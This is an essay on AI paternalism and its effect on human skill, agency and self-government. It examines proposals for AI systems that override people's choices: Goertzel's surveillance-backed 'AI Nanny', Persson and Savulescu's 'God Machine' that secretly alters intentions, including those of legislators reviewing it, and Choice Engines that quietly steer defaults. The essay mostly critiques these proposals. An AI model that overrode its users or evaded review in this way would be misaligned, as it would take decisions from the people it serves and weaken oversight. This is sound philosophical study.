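# Paternalism in AI systems that manage human choices, and its effect on human abilities

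## What paternalism by machine means, and which abilities are at stake

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices without their consent in order to benefit them. Examples include a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor's decision to keep a bad diagnosis from a patient. Governments, professionals and relatives have usually been the ones to interfere, but AI systems could take over part of that role. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month. Most of that use is far from paternalistic, but more powerful systems could make decisions for people or administer whole societies for the public's own good.

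"Machine management" here means any arrangement, from personal advice to public administration, in which an AI system steers, makes or enforces decisions about people's lives. People have long worried that those whom others look after may lose the ability to look after themselves, and the same worry applies to machine management. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what the system does. It also depends on what "able" means, since the word covers several abilities, and one can improve while another declines.

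### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

- **Interference:** Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- **No consent:** X does Z without Y's consent.
- **Benefit:** X does Z only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

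Each of these conditions has awkward cases. Suppose a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's best interests. The child never had a legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no clear interference with the child's liberty. The consent condition is easier to meet than it looks, because it requires only a lack of consent, not a refusal. Someone who doesn't know that anyone is steering her has not consented, even if she never objects, and software can reorder a list of options without anyone noticing.

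The benefit condition excludes much of what people dislike in commercial technology. A savings app that steers customers into expensive funds because its owner collects the fees is exploitative rather than paternalistic. Mixed motives are harder to classify, since a company may want its users to do well and also want them to keep paying. Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in this condition is too strong.

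With a machine, it is also unclear who X is, since the benefit condition depends on what X believes. Usually this doesn't matter much, because a developer, an employer or a ministry chose the system's goals and can be treated as X. It would matter for a system that worked out for itself what was good for people. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when, if ever, such a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

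Other writers define paternalism differently. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophy paper, counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as with their liberty, so a system could be paternalistic without blocking any choice. The term has become even looser in medicine. The survey *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes a definition of "AI paternalism" as independent decision-making by AI with little or no participation by the patient. This definition drops the requirement that the interference be for the person's benefit, the feature that separates paternalism from simply excluding someone from a decision.

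People who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it may go. A soft paternalist would interfere only when the person may not be acting voluntarily and knowingly. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. The soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, stop him even if he knows. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) states the soft view as the claim that paternalism is justifiable only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way.

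Paternalism can also differ in whether it corrects a person's means or replaces their ends. Suppose an onlooker restrains a man who is trying to jump out of a window. If the man believes he will float to the ground, the onlooker is correcting a mistake about means, but if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the onlooker is replacing his end with another. In Dworkin's terms, a "weak" paternalist is willing only to correct means, while a "strong" paternalist is willing to replace ends. Writers use these labels inconsistently (*Ethics of AI in Medicine*, for one, treats "soft" and "weak" as synonyms), so "correcting means" and "replacing ends" are safer terms.

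Software can replace a patient's goal with a different one without anyone deciding to overrule her. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and not by its quality. A patient who would give up some months of life for more comfort gets a ranking that serves a different goal from hers, and she can't tell this from the ranking.

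### Four things that "ability" can mean

*Skill* is what a person can do unaided. *Capability*, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the word, is what a person has a real opportunity to do or be, with whatever help is available. Someone who cannot calculate compound interest but has an honest adviser has little financial skill but fairly high financial capability. A trained accountant in a town without a bank has high financial skill but fairly low financial capability.

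*Agency* is the capacity to form one's own aims and to shape one's future by acting on them. It differs from capability because a person can have excellent options and still go along with whichever one somebody else picked. The remaining kind of ability is a society's ability to govern itself, which includes noticing that an arrangement has gone wrong and changing it.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a dilemma posed by systems that make people much better at choosing the means to their ends. People who refuse to use these systems must compete with others who do, and may lose faith in their own agency. People who accept them become more effective, but the priorities that determine where they end up come less and less from themselves. Both choices threaten agency, which suggests that declining the help is not safe.

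### One household under five degrees of management

Suppose a couple has two salaries, a mortgage, credit card debt at 20% interest and almost no retirement savings. They would like to retire at 65 and take their children abroad every summer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) grades the paternalism of "Choice Engines", tools that take in facts about a person and recommend what to choose. In a case like theirs, choosing a retirement plan, an engine that only presents a menu need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of bad plans, such as extra clicks and "are you sure?" messages. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan except the one it rates best for the chooser, or makes the others exceedingly hard to get. The five degrees below also include systems that act for people and systems that govern them.

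**Advice.** The couple ask what to do, and the system recommends paying off the card before saving anything. They can ignore the recommendation, so the system isn't interfering with their choice or being paternalistic. The AI company Anthropic aims for roughly this relationship in *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of how its Claude models should behave, which calls for treating users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

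Advice can also teach. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define a *boost* as an intervention that targets a person's competence and lets the person decide whether to use it. They cite an experiment in which owners of very small businesses learned rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers and writing an IOU for every transfer between them. The training improved the owners' financial practices and revenues, and had a larger effect than a standard accounting course. An AI adviser that taught the couple a rule like that would be boosting them. One that only told them how much to transfer on the first of each month would raise their capability but not their skill.

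**Defaults.** Now the employer's system enrols the couple in a pension plan unless they opt out. This is a *nudge*, which steers a choice by changing how it is presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff stress that classic nudges work by using weaknesses such as inertia. Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees commit now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, relies on this inertia.

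Whether nudges count as paternalism is disputed. Their inventors called the approach "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin points out that their definition lacks his interference condition, and that "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" with little loss. AI makes the question harder by tailoring the steering to each person. A standard default would be a mistake for this couple, who should clear a debt at 20% first, and a system with access to their accounts could detect that. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that such Choice Engines can preserve autonomy while correcting biases. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works, and that an opt-out does not make the steering acceptable. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI optimised for users' well-being, concedes that labels and defaults can steer people even when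 they have opted in.

**Acting on their behalf.** The couple give a system access to their accounts. It pays the bills, refinances the mortgage and moves the savings around. They asked for this, so it isn't paternalism, though stopping them might be. Sunstein observes in *Choosing Not to Choose* that many people want to hand retirement decisions to an institution they trust, and that insisting they choose for themselves can be paternalistic. How much agency the couple give up depends on how much they ask the system to do. In research on how AI use can disempower people, Anthropic treats this as a matter of degree, with asking about one minor decision far from delegating all of them. If the system cancels the summer trips to improve the retirement projection, and the couple never told it how to weigh the two, it has started to choose their goals for them.

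**Veto.** The couple try to pay for a holiday with a payday loan, and their bank's system refuses the transaction for their own good. This is the first of the five degrees that clearly combines interference, lack of consent and the aim of benefiting the person. Proposals for AI guardians, systems with the power to stop people from doing gravely harmful things, belong here.

A soft version of the refusal would hold the payment until the couple confirmed that they understood the interest rate, while a hard version would block it regardless. A system that blocked the loan because it would wreck the couple's own retirement plan would be correcting their means, whereas one that blocked it because it rated summers abroad as a waste of money would be replacing their ends. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* gives four requirements for justified benevolent interference: a substantial and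 preventable harm, a high likelihood of preventing it, benefits that outweigh the risks, and the least restrictive method that works. A flat ban on the loan looks weakest on the last requirement, at least if plainly stating the cost would have put most couples off.

If the couple had asked for the veto themselves a year earlier, knowing their own habits, Laukkonen and colleagues would call it "consented guidance" rather than "technocratic imposition", because users have authorised the system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. But when the couple change their minds at the checkout, somebody has to decide which of their two wishes counts, and the definition of paternalism doesn't settle that.

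**Administration of a population.** An AI system might set pension contributions, credit limits and benefits for everyone in a country. Compulsory pensions, a familiar human precedent, are among Dworkin's opening examples of paternalism. The conditions for paternalism would hold for each citizen who would prefer other arrangements, including those outvoted by a majority. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* objects on related grounds to letting a pre-selected group choose the norms that robots uphold, because the robots may then enforce norms that an authority unilaterally decided others ought to follow for their own good.

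The table gives the likely effect on each kind of ability. These are predictions based on reasoning about the case, and nobody has studied such a household in an experiment.

| Degree | Paternalism? | Skill | Capability | Agency | Collective self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | No | Rises if the advice teaches | Rises | Intact | Little change |
| Defaults | Disputed | Little change | Rises if the default fits | Weaker if they never notice the steering | Weaker if one firm sets defaults for millions |
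| Acting on their behalf | Not if they asked | Falls with disuse | Rises a lot | Depends on who sets the aims | Little change at first |
| Veto | Yes, unless they asked | Less practice at judging risks | Fewer options now, perhaps more later | Falls, at least for now | Depends on who writes the prohibitions |
| Administration | Yes, for anyone who would choose otherwise | Falls | May be highest of all | Falls | Falls sharply if voters cannot revise the system |

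The conflict is clearest in administration. The couple might retire comfortably and never fall into debt again, while their country's parliament no longer knows how to run a pension system.

### Why requested help can still create dependence

Ten years after the couple handed over their accounts, neither of them knows what rate they pay on the mortgage or how to move the pension, and the provider triples its fee. They are free to leave, but leaving would take more time and lead to more mistakes than they can accept. This makes them dependent on the system, even though no one has interfered with them.

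*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that small acts of delegation add up to a transfer of agency, which is why surface consent is poor evidence of autonomy. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) uses the term "autonomy trap" for consent that limits a person's later self-determination in ways the person cannot fully appreciate when giving it. Its example is people who let a developer train on their data, which makes it possible to create synthetic versions of them. The household case fits less neatly, because the couple could have guessed that they would get out of practice, though they would have found it much harder to guess how difficult leaving would be.

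Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a practical test, which is to remove the intervention and see what people do. It was probably a nudge if they return to their earlier behaviour, and more likely a boost if the improvement persists. The same test can reveal deskilling, where people end up worse at the task than they were before the help began. Some competences do last. In one experiment that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite, people who learned to translate probabilities into frequencies showed no drop in performance after 15 weeks, though that is much shorter than a decade of delegating one's finances.

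Defaults may or may not have lasting benefits for people's abilities. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow that years of nudged saving might become a habit that survives the nudge, and they call this an empirical question. Dworkin suspects that defaults don't improve how people reason, because doing well with a default rewards the habit of staying with defaults.

### Four positions

Supporters of AI guardians hold that people would be better off with a capable, well-designed system that has the power to prevent grave harm. Critics answer that people who live under such care lose the habits and skills of running their own lives, and eventually the ability to refuse it. A more optimistic camp thinks developers can build AI that leaves people more able, including when the system is switched off. Advocates of cognitive enhancement would rather raise people's own mental abilities, through education,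 drugs, genetic selection or devices connected to the brain, so that they need less managing.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does help from AI make people less able to do things alone, and does the loss last? Given a choice between a system that teaches and one that only saves effort, which do users pick, and which do developers build? Could a society that had handed much of its control to AI take it back? Would enhancing people with drugs and devices make them more independent than well-designed AI does, or would it make them dependent on the suppliers?

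Experiments cannot settle how much skill, agency or self-government it is reasonable to give up for a large gain in capability, or who gets to decide, because these are questions about values.

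## The case for AI guardians and guides

Supporters of AI guardians usually start from harms that nobody else can prevent. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has proposed a machine that would police dangerous technology worldwide. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have imagined one that stops individuals from committing atrocities. Cass Sunstein's Choice Engines are more modest and are meant to help people pick a car or a pension they won't regret.

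Only Sunstein's proposal is mainly about paternalism. A machine that stops a murder does so to protect the victim, and people who object to helmet laws still accept laws against murder. This makes the guardians easier to defend than they first appear, but a good argument for a machine that blocks murder does not by itself justify one that blocks payday loans. Goertzel's machine falls in between, because he wants it to protect humanity from itself.

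### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Suppose a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joined forces with terrorists who wanted to bring down civilisation. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, asks what such a group could do now, and what it could do with the technology of a couple of decades later. His argument for a guardian has five premises:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
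2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less able to monitor what others are developing and to step in before a disaster.
4. A guardian is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable.

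Goertzel treats the fifth premise as a value judgement and the others as likely but uncertain. He also thinks the alternatives are worse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted humanity to give up only certain dangerous technologies, but somebody would have to enforce this, and Goertzel considers government regulators too slow. Others wanted to give up much more, but if the United States gave up AI and synthetic biology, he expects that China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

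The machine he sketches would be somewhat more intelligent than people. (He puts the gap at roughly that between humans and apes, which is a generous reading of "somewhat".) It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge force of robots, with connections to factories, self-driving cars and buildings. Its builders would program the following goals and limits into it:

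- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
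- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misreading its goals

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up, and then leaves. The comparison fits his design less well than he suggests, because after 200 years control passes to another AI rather than back to people. Growing up therefore means learning what kind of successor to build. He admits that the number 200 is arbitrary, and that people might launch the machine again if they still hadn't solved the problem by then. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever. That nanny would never leave, which is hard to reconcile with his fifth premise.

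The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which may be wrong. According to *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building a "Friendly AI", a far more intelligent system that keeps human-friendly goals. Goertzel thinks the hard part of Friendly AI is keeping its goals stable while it redesigns itself, and his machine would hardly redesign itself. He has a fair point about stability, but the builders would still have to define what counts as a threatening technology, or as something a majority would oppose, precisely enough for a machine with a robot army to act on it. Goertzel concedes that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the machine could misread even the instruction to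 listen to people who say it is misreading its instructions.

He openly admits that if somebody spotted a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, people could not undo it. His entire reply to this objection is "Oops." He defends the idea by comparing it to government, which he says is also odious but which people keep because the alternatives are worse.

The first three premises support much less than a nanny. If people can't keep track of dangerous research, they could build a system that monitors it and reports to governments but has no robots. To justify a ruler instead of a monitor, Goertzel must also claim that governments would fail to act on the warnings in time. He describes them as slow and unsophisticated, but a good enough monitor would remedy part of that, and he doesn't consider how much.

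### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer that makes atrocities impossible. They don't expect anyone to build it soon, if ever. They use the thought experiment to examine whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea has any rational basis.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe a hypothetical machine that monitors everyone's mental states. When it detects that someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, it changes that person's mind or makes them forget the whole thing. This takes nanoseconds, and the person doesn't notice. The machine does not intervene in lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because they think interference with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

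Most people would presumably go through life without ever triggering the machine. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people stay free, using a thought experiment borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman has a mechanism in her brain that would force her to do the right thing if she were about to choose the wrong one. She weighs the reasons and chooses the right thing anyway, so the mechanism stays idle. She seems to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because she made her decision in the same way. Persson and Savulescu conclude that a person can act freely and responsibly even if she could not have acted otherwise.

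The machine's proponents make a different argument about the people whose minds it does change. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that the law already forbids serious crimes, and that the absence of victims outweighs any loss from making these crimes impossible. This is the strongest part of their case. A right to autonomy doesn't plausibly include a right to torture a child, so it's hard to see what a would-be torturer could complain about.

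### The freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris replies that doing right means something only if people are also free to do wrong. He calls this the "freedom to fall", after a line of Milton's. He had already argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) that the only reliable ways to make people morally better are upbringing, education and methods that raise mental abilities in general. On his view, being good requires choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, rather than merely not doing it.

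Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, argues that a mechanism can take something away from people even if it never intervenes. He thinks a man loses something when a government secretly cancels his passport, even if he never tries to travel and never finds out. Harris thinks he would likewise lose something if the machine erased his Italian while he slept, even if he died without needing it or knowing it was gone. This seems right, and it means that the machine takes something from everyone, including people in whose choices it never intervenes.

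People lose little when they lose the ability to commit murder, which, unlike the ability to speak Italian, mostly isn't worth having. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, raises essentially this problem for the objection, which still has to explain why the freedom to fall should matter more than people actually behaving well. Harris also claims that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu can easily answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion, and they think that nothing anyone learns from committing a murder is worth the murder.

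Another of Harris's cases is harder to dismiss. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if things become unbearable, and Harris imagines the machine secretly swapping the pills for sugar. Persson and Savulescu never propose this, and a machine that keeps to their short list wouldn't do it. But one more entry on the list would permit the swap, which would be fully paternalistic because the patients threaten no one else. Harris also doubts that the machine would keep to any list, because it would have to reason for itself to tell a grave wrong from a lesser one. It might then decide to do something monstrous, such as making all future children blind to spare them temptation.

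Garry Young raises a different kind of doubt. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (Young, 2020) questions whether the story is intelligible, given how philosophers usually connect beliefs and desires to intentions. A man who wants his rival dead, has a knife in his hand and believes he could use it would normally form an intention to kill. If the machine deletes only the intention, the wish and the belief remain, and presumably produce the same intention a moment later. If it deletes the wish as well, it changes much more of the man than a single decision. This doesn't prove that the machine is impossible, since people do abandon plans while still wanting the result, but it suggests that blocking only the decision is a less modest intervention than it appears.

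Young also points out that people in this world would know about the machine. Someone who refrains from murder today knows they could have done otherwise, whereas someone living under the machine knows that murder is impossible, so it's unclear what there is to praise. This is a problem for the locked-room case that Persson and Savulescu use in reply to Harris. They argue that a person who stays in a room without realising that the door is locked stays freely, because the lock plays no part in her thinking. That argument doesn't cover a lock that everyone knows about. The objection has limited force, though, because most people never consider murder, and the machine wouldn't change that.

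The criticism that matters most for AI guardians is political. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to dominate them. In Pettit's example, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Because the God Machine's techniques could control any motive, Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether, even if it never acts.

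"Altogether" is probably too strong. Police forces could also do far more to people than they do, and whether citizens count as dominated depends on who controls the police. Much therefore depends on who controls the machine. Persson and Savulescu, replying to a similar challenge from Harris, suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing and torturing the innocent, would stay permanently on the forbidden list, and others on the permitted list. If members were about to vote to change either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu point out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise.

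This answers part of Sparrow's worry but makes the rest worse. If the assembly can edit the lists, whoever controls the assembly can use them to control everybody's motives. If it can't, nobody can misuse or correct the lists, and a legislator who has found a real mistake will change her mind without knowing why. Persson and Savulescu lock a few entries and leave the rest open, which is sensible if the locked entries are right and precisely worded. But "killing innocent and non-consenting people" leaves unclear whether abortion or bombing in wartime counts.

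Savulescu and Persson want people to become morally better because they doubt that humanity can otherwise handle its own technology. Sparrow also objects that the same flawed institutions would build and run any technology for changing motives, and that an authoritarian government would find it easier to make people docile than to make them good. A society with institutions strong enough to prevent this might not need the technology. The objection applies equally to Goertzel, who accepts that his AI nanny would require either extensive cooperation between governments or one party imposing it on everyone else.

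### Choice Engines and people's real interests

Sunstein's case starts from the problem that measures meant to help people often help people other than the ones they are meant for. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels influence people with good self-control more than people who lack it, although the labels are mainly meant for the second group. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Some people would pay to receive reports on their home energy use, and others would pay not to. A policy can therefore improve average behaviour and still leave people worse off overall. An AI that knew who needed which kind of help could do better, for example by sending the energy reports only to people who want them and would benefit.

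An AI guardian or guide has to work out what a person's interests are, as distinct from what the person chooses. Sunstein is particularly concerned with *present bias*, the tendency to give too little weight to later costs and benefits. It leads people to impose costs on their future selves, and he calls these costs *internalities*. His main example is fuel economy. He cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4% a year, as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price.

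A simple model shows what a Choice Engine would do with a finding like this. Suppose an efficient car costs $P$ more than a thirstier one and saves fuel with a discounted value of $S$. Let $\beta$ be the weight that the buyer gives to those savings, with $\beta = 1$ meaning full weight, and let $t$ be the dollar value of everything else that the buyer likes or dislikes about the efficient car. The buyer chooses it if

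$$\beta S + t > P.$$

Suppose the efficient car costs $3,000 more and saves $800 a year for ten years. At a 4% discount rate, the savings are worth about $6,500. A buyer with $t = 0$ who weights the savings as Gillingham's buyers did will value them at roughly $1,000 to $2,500 and turn the car down. The Choice Engine sets $\beta$ to 1, calculates that the buyer would gain about $3,500, and ranks the efficient car first.

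A refusal doesn't reveal $\beta$. A perfectly patient buyer who hates the way the car drives, and would pay $4,000 to avoid it, also turns it down. So does one who plans to sell the car after three years and expects to save only about $2,200, at least if the resale price doesn't reflect the lower running costs. An engine that assumes present bias will "correct" both buyers and make them worse off. It can reduce this risk by asking people about their plans and by looking for the same pattern across many purchases, since someone who underweights running costs for cars, fridges and boilers is probably not expressing a taste in cars. But it never observes the bias directly, so it always needs some assumption about which part of a choice is a mistake.

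The same assumption matters for whole populations. Sunstein reports that the US Department of Transportation under the Obama administration projected $633 billion in total benefits from fuel economy rules over fifteen years, 84% of it from drivers' savings on fuel. The rules helped drivers if they had overlooked those savings, but most of the supposed benefit is much more doubtful if they had simply preferred larger or faster cars.

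A correct estimate of $\beta$ doesn't determine what the engine should do with it. Sunstein admits that calling present bias a mistake assumes that a person today and in twenty years is one self, with equal claims to consideration at both times. He accepts that assumption, but notes that someone could see life as a series of selves and care less about the later ones. He also allows that impatience can be useful, because it gets people to quit smoking or leave a bad relationship. An engine that treated all impatience as error would sometimes talk people out of good decisions.

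An engine can also fail in ways unrelated to inference. Sunstein warns that it might have behavioural biases of its own, including human ones, and that a self-interested provider could build one that steers workers into plans with high fees. His remedies are legal safeguards and a high degree of freedom of choice. He suggests, for instance, that an engine could rank cars as Good, Better and Best while showing people the other options if they ask. The Cosmos Institute objects that an opt-out doesn't make the steering acceptable, and this objection is strongest where the engine is usually right. The institute describes a system that knows better than the individual what she will want next year, and it's not obvious why anyone would keep overruling it.

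Research on ordinary nudges gives some indication of how much an AI guide would steer people's choices. The best-known estimate comes from *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022), which pooled more than 400 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a respectable size for a cheap intervention. But journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) corrected the same data for this, and the average fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even though the average one does almost nothing.

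*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided publication bias by including all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run, which covered 23 million people. Those nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The effect is real but not large, and it is worthwhile when a better letter costs nothing to send.

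These results weaken both Sunstein's case and that of his critics. Choice Engines that work like ordinary nudges won't save many people from bad pensions or take over many people's lives. Personalisation is supposed to make the engines more effective, and the uneven effects of labels give some reason to think it could, because an average near zero may hide people whom the right message would help a lot. But none of these meta-analyses tests an AI that tailors its steering to each person, so a large benefit from Choice Engines remains unproven.

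### Changing the rules instead of the outcomes

In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) proposes a way for a very powerful AI to help people without running their lives. He starts from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which is meant to make the law predictable so that people can plan around it. On this view, the law is there to give people a stable setting in which they can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

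He worries about two kinds of harmful help. One is help so reliable that people stop trying, and the other is help that breaks the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. He illustrates the second with an AI that wants someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. This looks like a tiny intervention. But if she had done nothing all her life, the AI would have given her the whole million. If she earns $e$, she ends up with

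$$\max(e,\ 1{,}000{,}000),$$

and until she passes a million, nothing she does affects the total. Now suppose a different AI gives everyone a flat million and leaves them alone. She ends up with $e + 1{,}000{,}000$, and every dollar that she earns is an extra dollar. The second AI has given her 4,000 times as much money and interfered with her life less.

Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a powerful AI could improve the background rules of life, keep them stable and simple enough for people to understand, and otherwise stay out of the way. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know that gravity won't adapt to their needs, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. (Modern law, he adds, does badly by this standard, because no single person can know all of it.)

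The distinction between setting rules and steering outcomes is hard to maintain for an AI that could foresee the results of every possible rule, because it might steer by choosing the rule that produces the results it prefers. Yudkowsky recognizes this problem. In his example, if the AI handed over the flat million so that the woman would end up with exactly $1,999,750, he would count that as the old kind of interference, even though the money is the same. The distinction therefore depends on how the AI reached its decision, which she cannot check.

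I think the distinction survives in a slightly different form.

If an AI must announce one rule in advance and apply it to everybody, it can't use that rule to give each of a billion people the particular life it has picked out for them, even with perfect foresight. It can steer one person to a chosen outcome only if it can treat her differently from her neighbour. General and stable rules therefore protect individuals from steering, whatever the AI's reasons for choosing the rules, and people can check whether a rule is general and stable without knowing those reasons.

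Yudkowsky's proposal still has two weaknesses. A reader of his post objected that the improvements people want, unlike gravity, involve complicated human concepts, so applying the rules might itself take intelligence. "Nobody can be cruel" is a short rule, but it is hard to predict how a superhuman judge would apply it. The second weakness is that somebody still has to write the rules. The proposal protects each person's control over her own life but does little for a society's ability to govern itself, because the public can lose control of the framework in which they all live if an AI sets the rules for everyone.

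The God Machine does surprisingly well on Yudkowsky's test. "No one can commit murder" is about as simple and general as a rule can be, and people could plan their lives around it as they do around gravity. Most people would also be able to do more, since they could walk anywhere at night without fear of violence. Their skills would hardly change, though they would lose any practice they now get in resisting the urge to kill. But the test doesn't detect whether a stable, general rule works by rewriting people's minds, as the God Machine's does. A machine that physically stopped the knife would enforce nearly the same rule without altering the attacker's mind. The worst effect is on self-government, because the God Machine would alter the decisions of the legislators who are supposed to review it.

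Goertzel's nanny gets a mixed result. Abolishing hunger and disease resembles the flat million, because everybody starts from a better position and what they do next still matters. But the ban on threatening technologies is unlike a law of nature, because researchers couldn't tell in advance which projects the machine would stop. That would depend on the forecasts of something far more intelligent than they are. The protection for majorities has a similar defect, because the machine would rely on its own prediction of what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, not on a vote. Two centuries of this would cover about eight generations, none of which would have had to manage a dangerous technology itself. Critics of protection claim that people would lose the competence to do so. That is a separate question, as is whether they could dismiss the machine early, but the design gives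 them little reason to stay in practice, since the next ruler is also an AI.

The least coercive Choice Engine can be the one that steers people the most. A pension system could forbid nothing but quietly adjust a worker's default contributions after every spending spree, so that she always retires with the same sum. She can opt out at any time, but unless she does, her own prudence or extravagance makes no difference to her retirement, just as in the case of the $250. By contrast, a law that bans pension plans with very high fees takes away options, but everyone can know what it requires, and a careful saver still ends up richer than a careless one. The worker therefore has a reason to keep her financial skill.

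Sunstein has a good reply, that he was trying to get away from uniform rules. A soda tax costs people who have no trouble with sugar and may barely affect those who do, and a ban on a product can badly hurt the few who need it. Tailored help avoids these harms by treating people differently, but that is also what makes steering possible. Some designs would keep most of the benefits of tailoring and most of the stability of uniform rules. An engine could show the worker the long-run cost of her spending, in terms suited to her circumstances, and then leave her contributions where she set them. The advice would be personal and the consequences of her choices would stay stable, but she would lose the automatic correction that would have helped her most if she ignored the advice.

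## The case that managed people become dependent

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1840, in *Democracy in America*, that it is "especially dangerous to enslave men in the minor details of life". He reasoned that a government that manages small affairs interferes with everyone daily, until they stop exercising their will, while one that demands obedience only on a few grave occasions burdens few people. By this standard, the pension system that quietly offsets a worker's spending sprees is more dangerous than the God Machine, which most people would never trigger.

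Tocqueville expected democracies to end up under guardians rather than tyrants. The power he describes is mild, and the people may even elect it. It keeps them safe, supplies what they need and manages their main concerns. He compares it to a parent, except that parents prepare children for adulthood and this power would keep citizens in "perpetual childhood". It seldom has to force anyone. Each task the government takes over gives people less reason to act and less practice, so they gradually lose the habit of running their own affairs. Elections then stop working as a safeguard, because people who have lost that habit can hardly choose good leaders.

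Tocqueville thought such a state would be short-lived, because bad rulers and incompetent citizens would soon bring it down. So far this looks too pessimistic. Many modern governments run pensions, schools and hospitals on a scale that nobody attempted in 1840, and their citizens still vote them out of office. But those governments employ huge numbers of teachers, judges and officials, who are also citizens and know how the country works. He proposed a similar remedy, giving part of the administration to bodies of private citizens. An AI system that ran a country might need very few such people, which would make his argument stronger than it was against any government he knew.

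### Enfeeblement without a hostile machine

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that if AI research achieves its goal, everyone could command an organisation of software agents and robots able to build bridges, run elections and teach children to read. One likely harm, which he calls *enfeeblement*, is that as machines take over the work, people lose the knowledge they would need to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" (quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, 2026).

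People could become dependent on AI systems even if the systems work as intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) points out that people might have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills once AIs run the economy. Surgeons, for example, train for many years, and each generation has to learn the skills from scratch. People have accepted this because somebody had to do the surgery. If machines do it better and for less money, it is sensible for a student to skip the training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also attributes enfeeblement to individually rational choices. It adds that people who delegate their finances, careers and relationships may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, which would make the process hard to stop.

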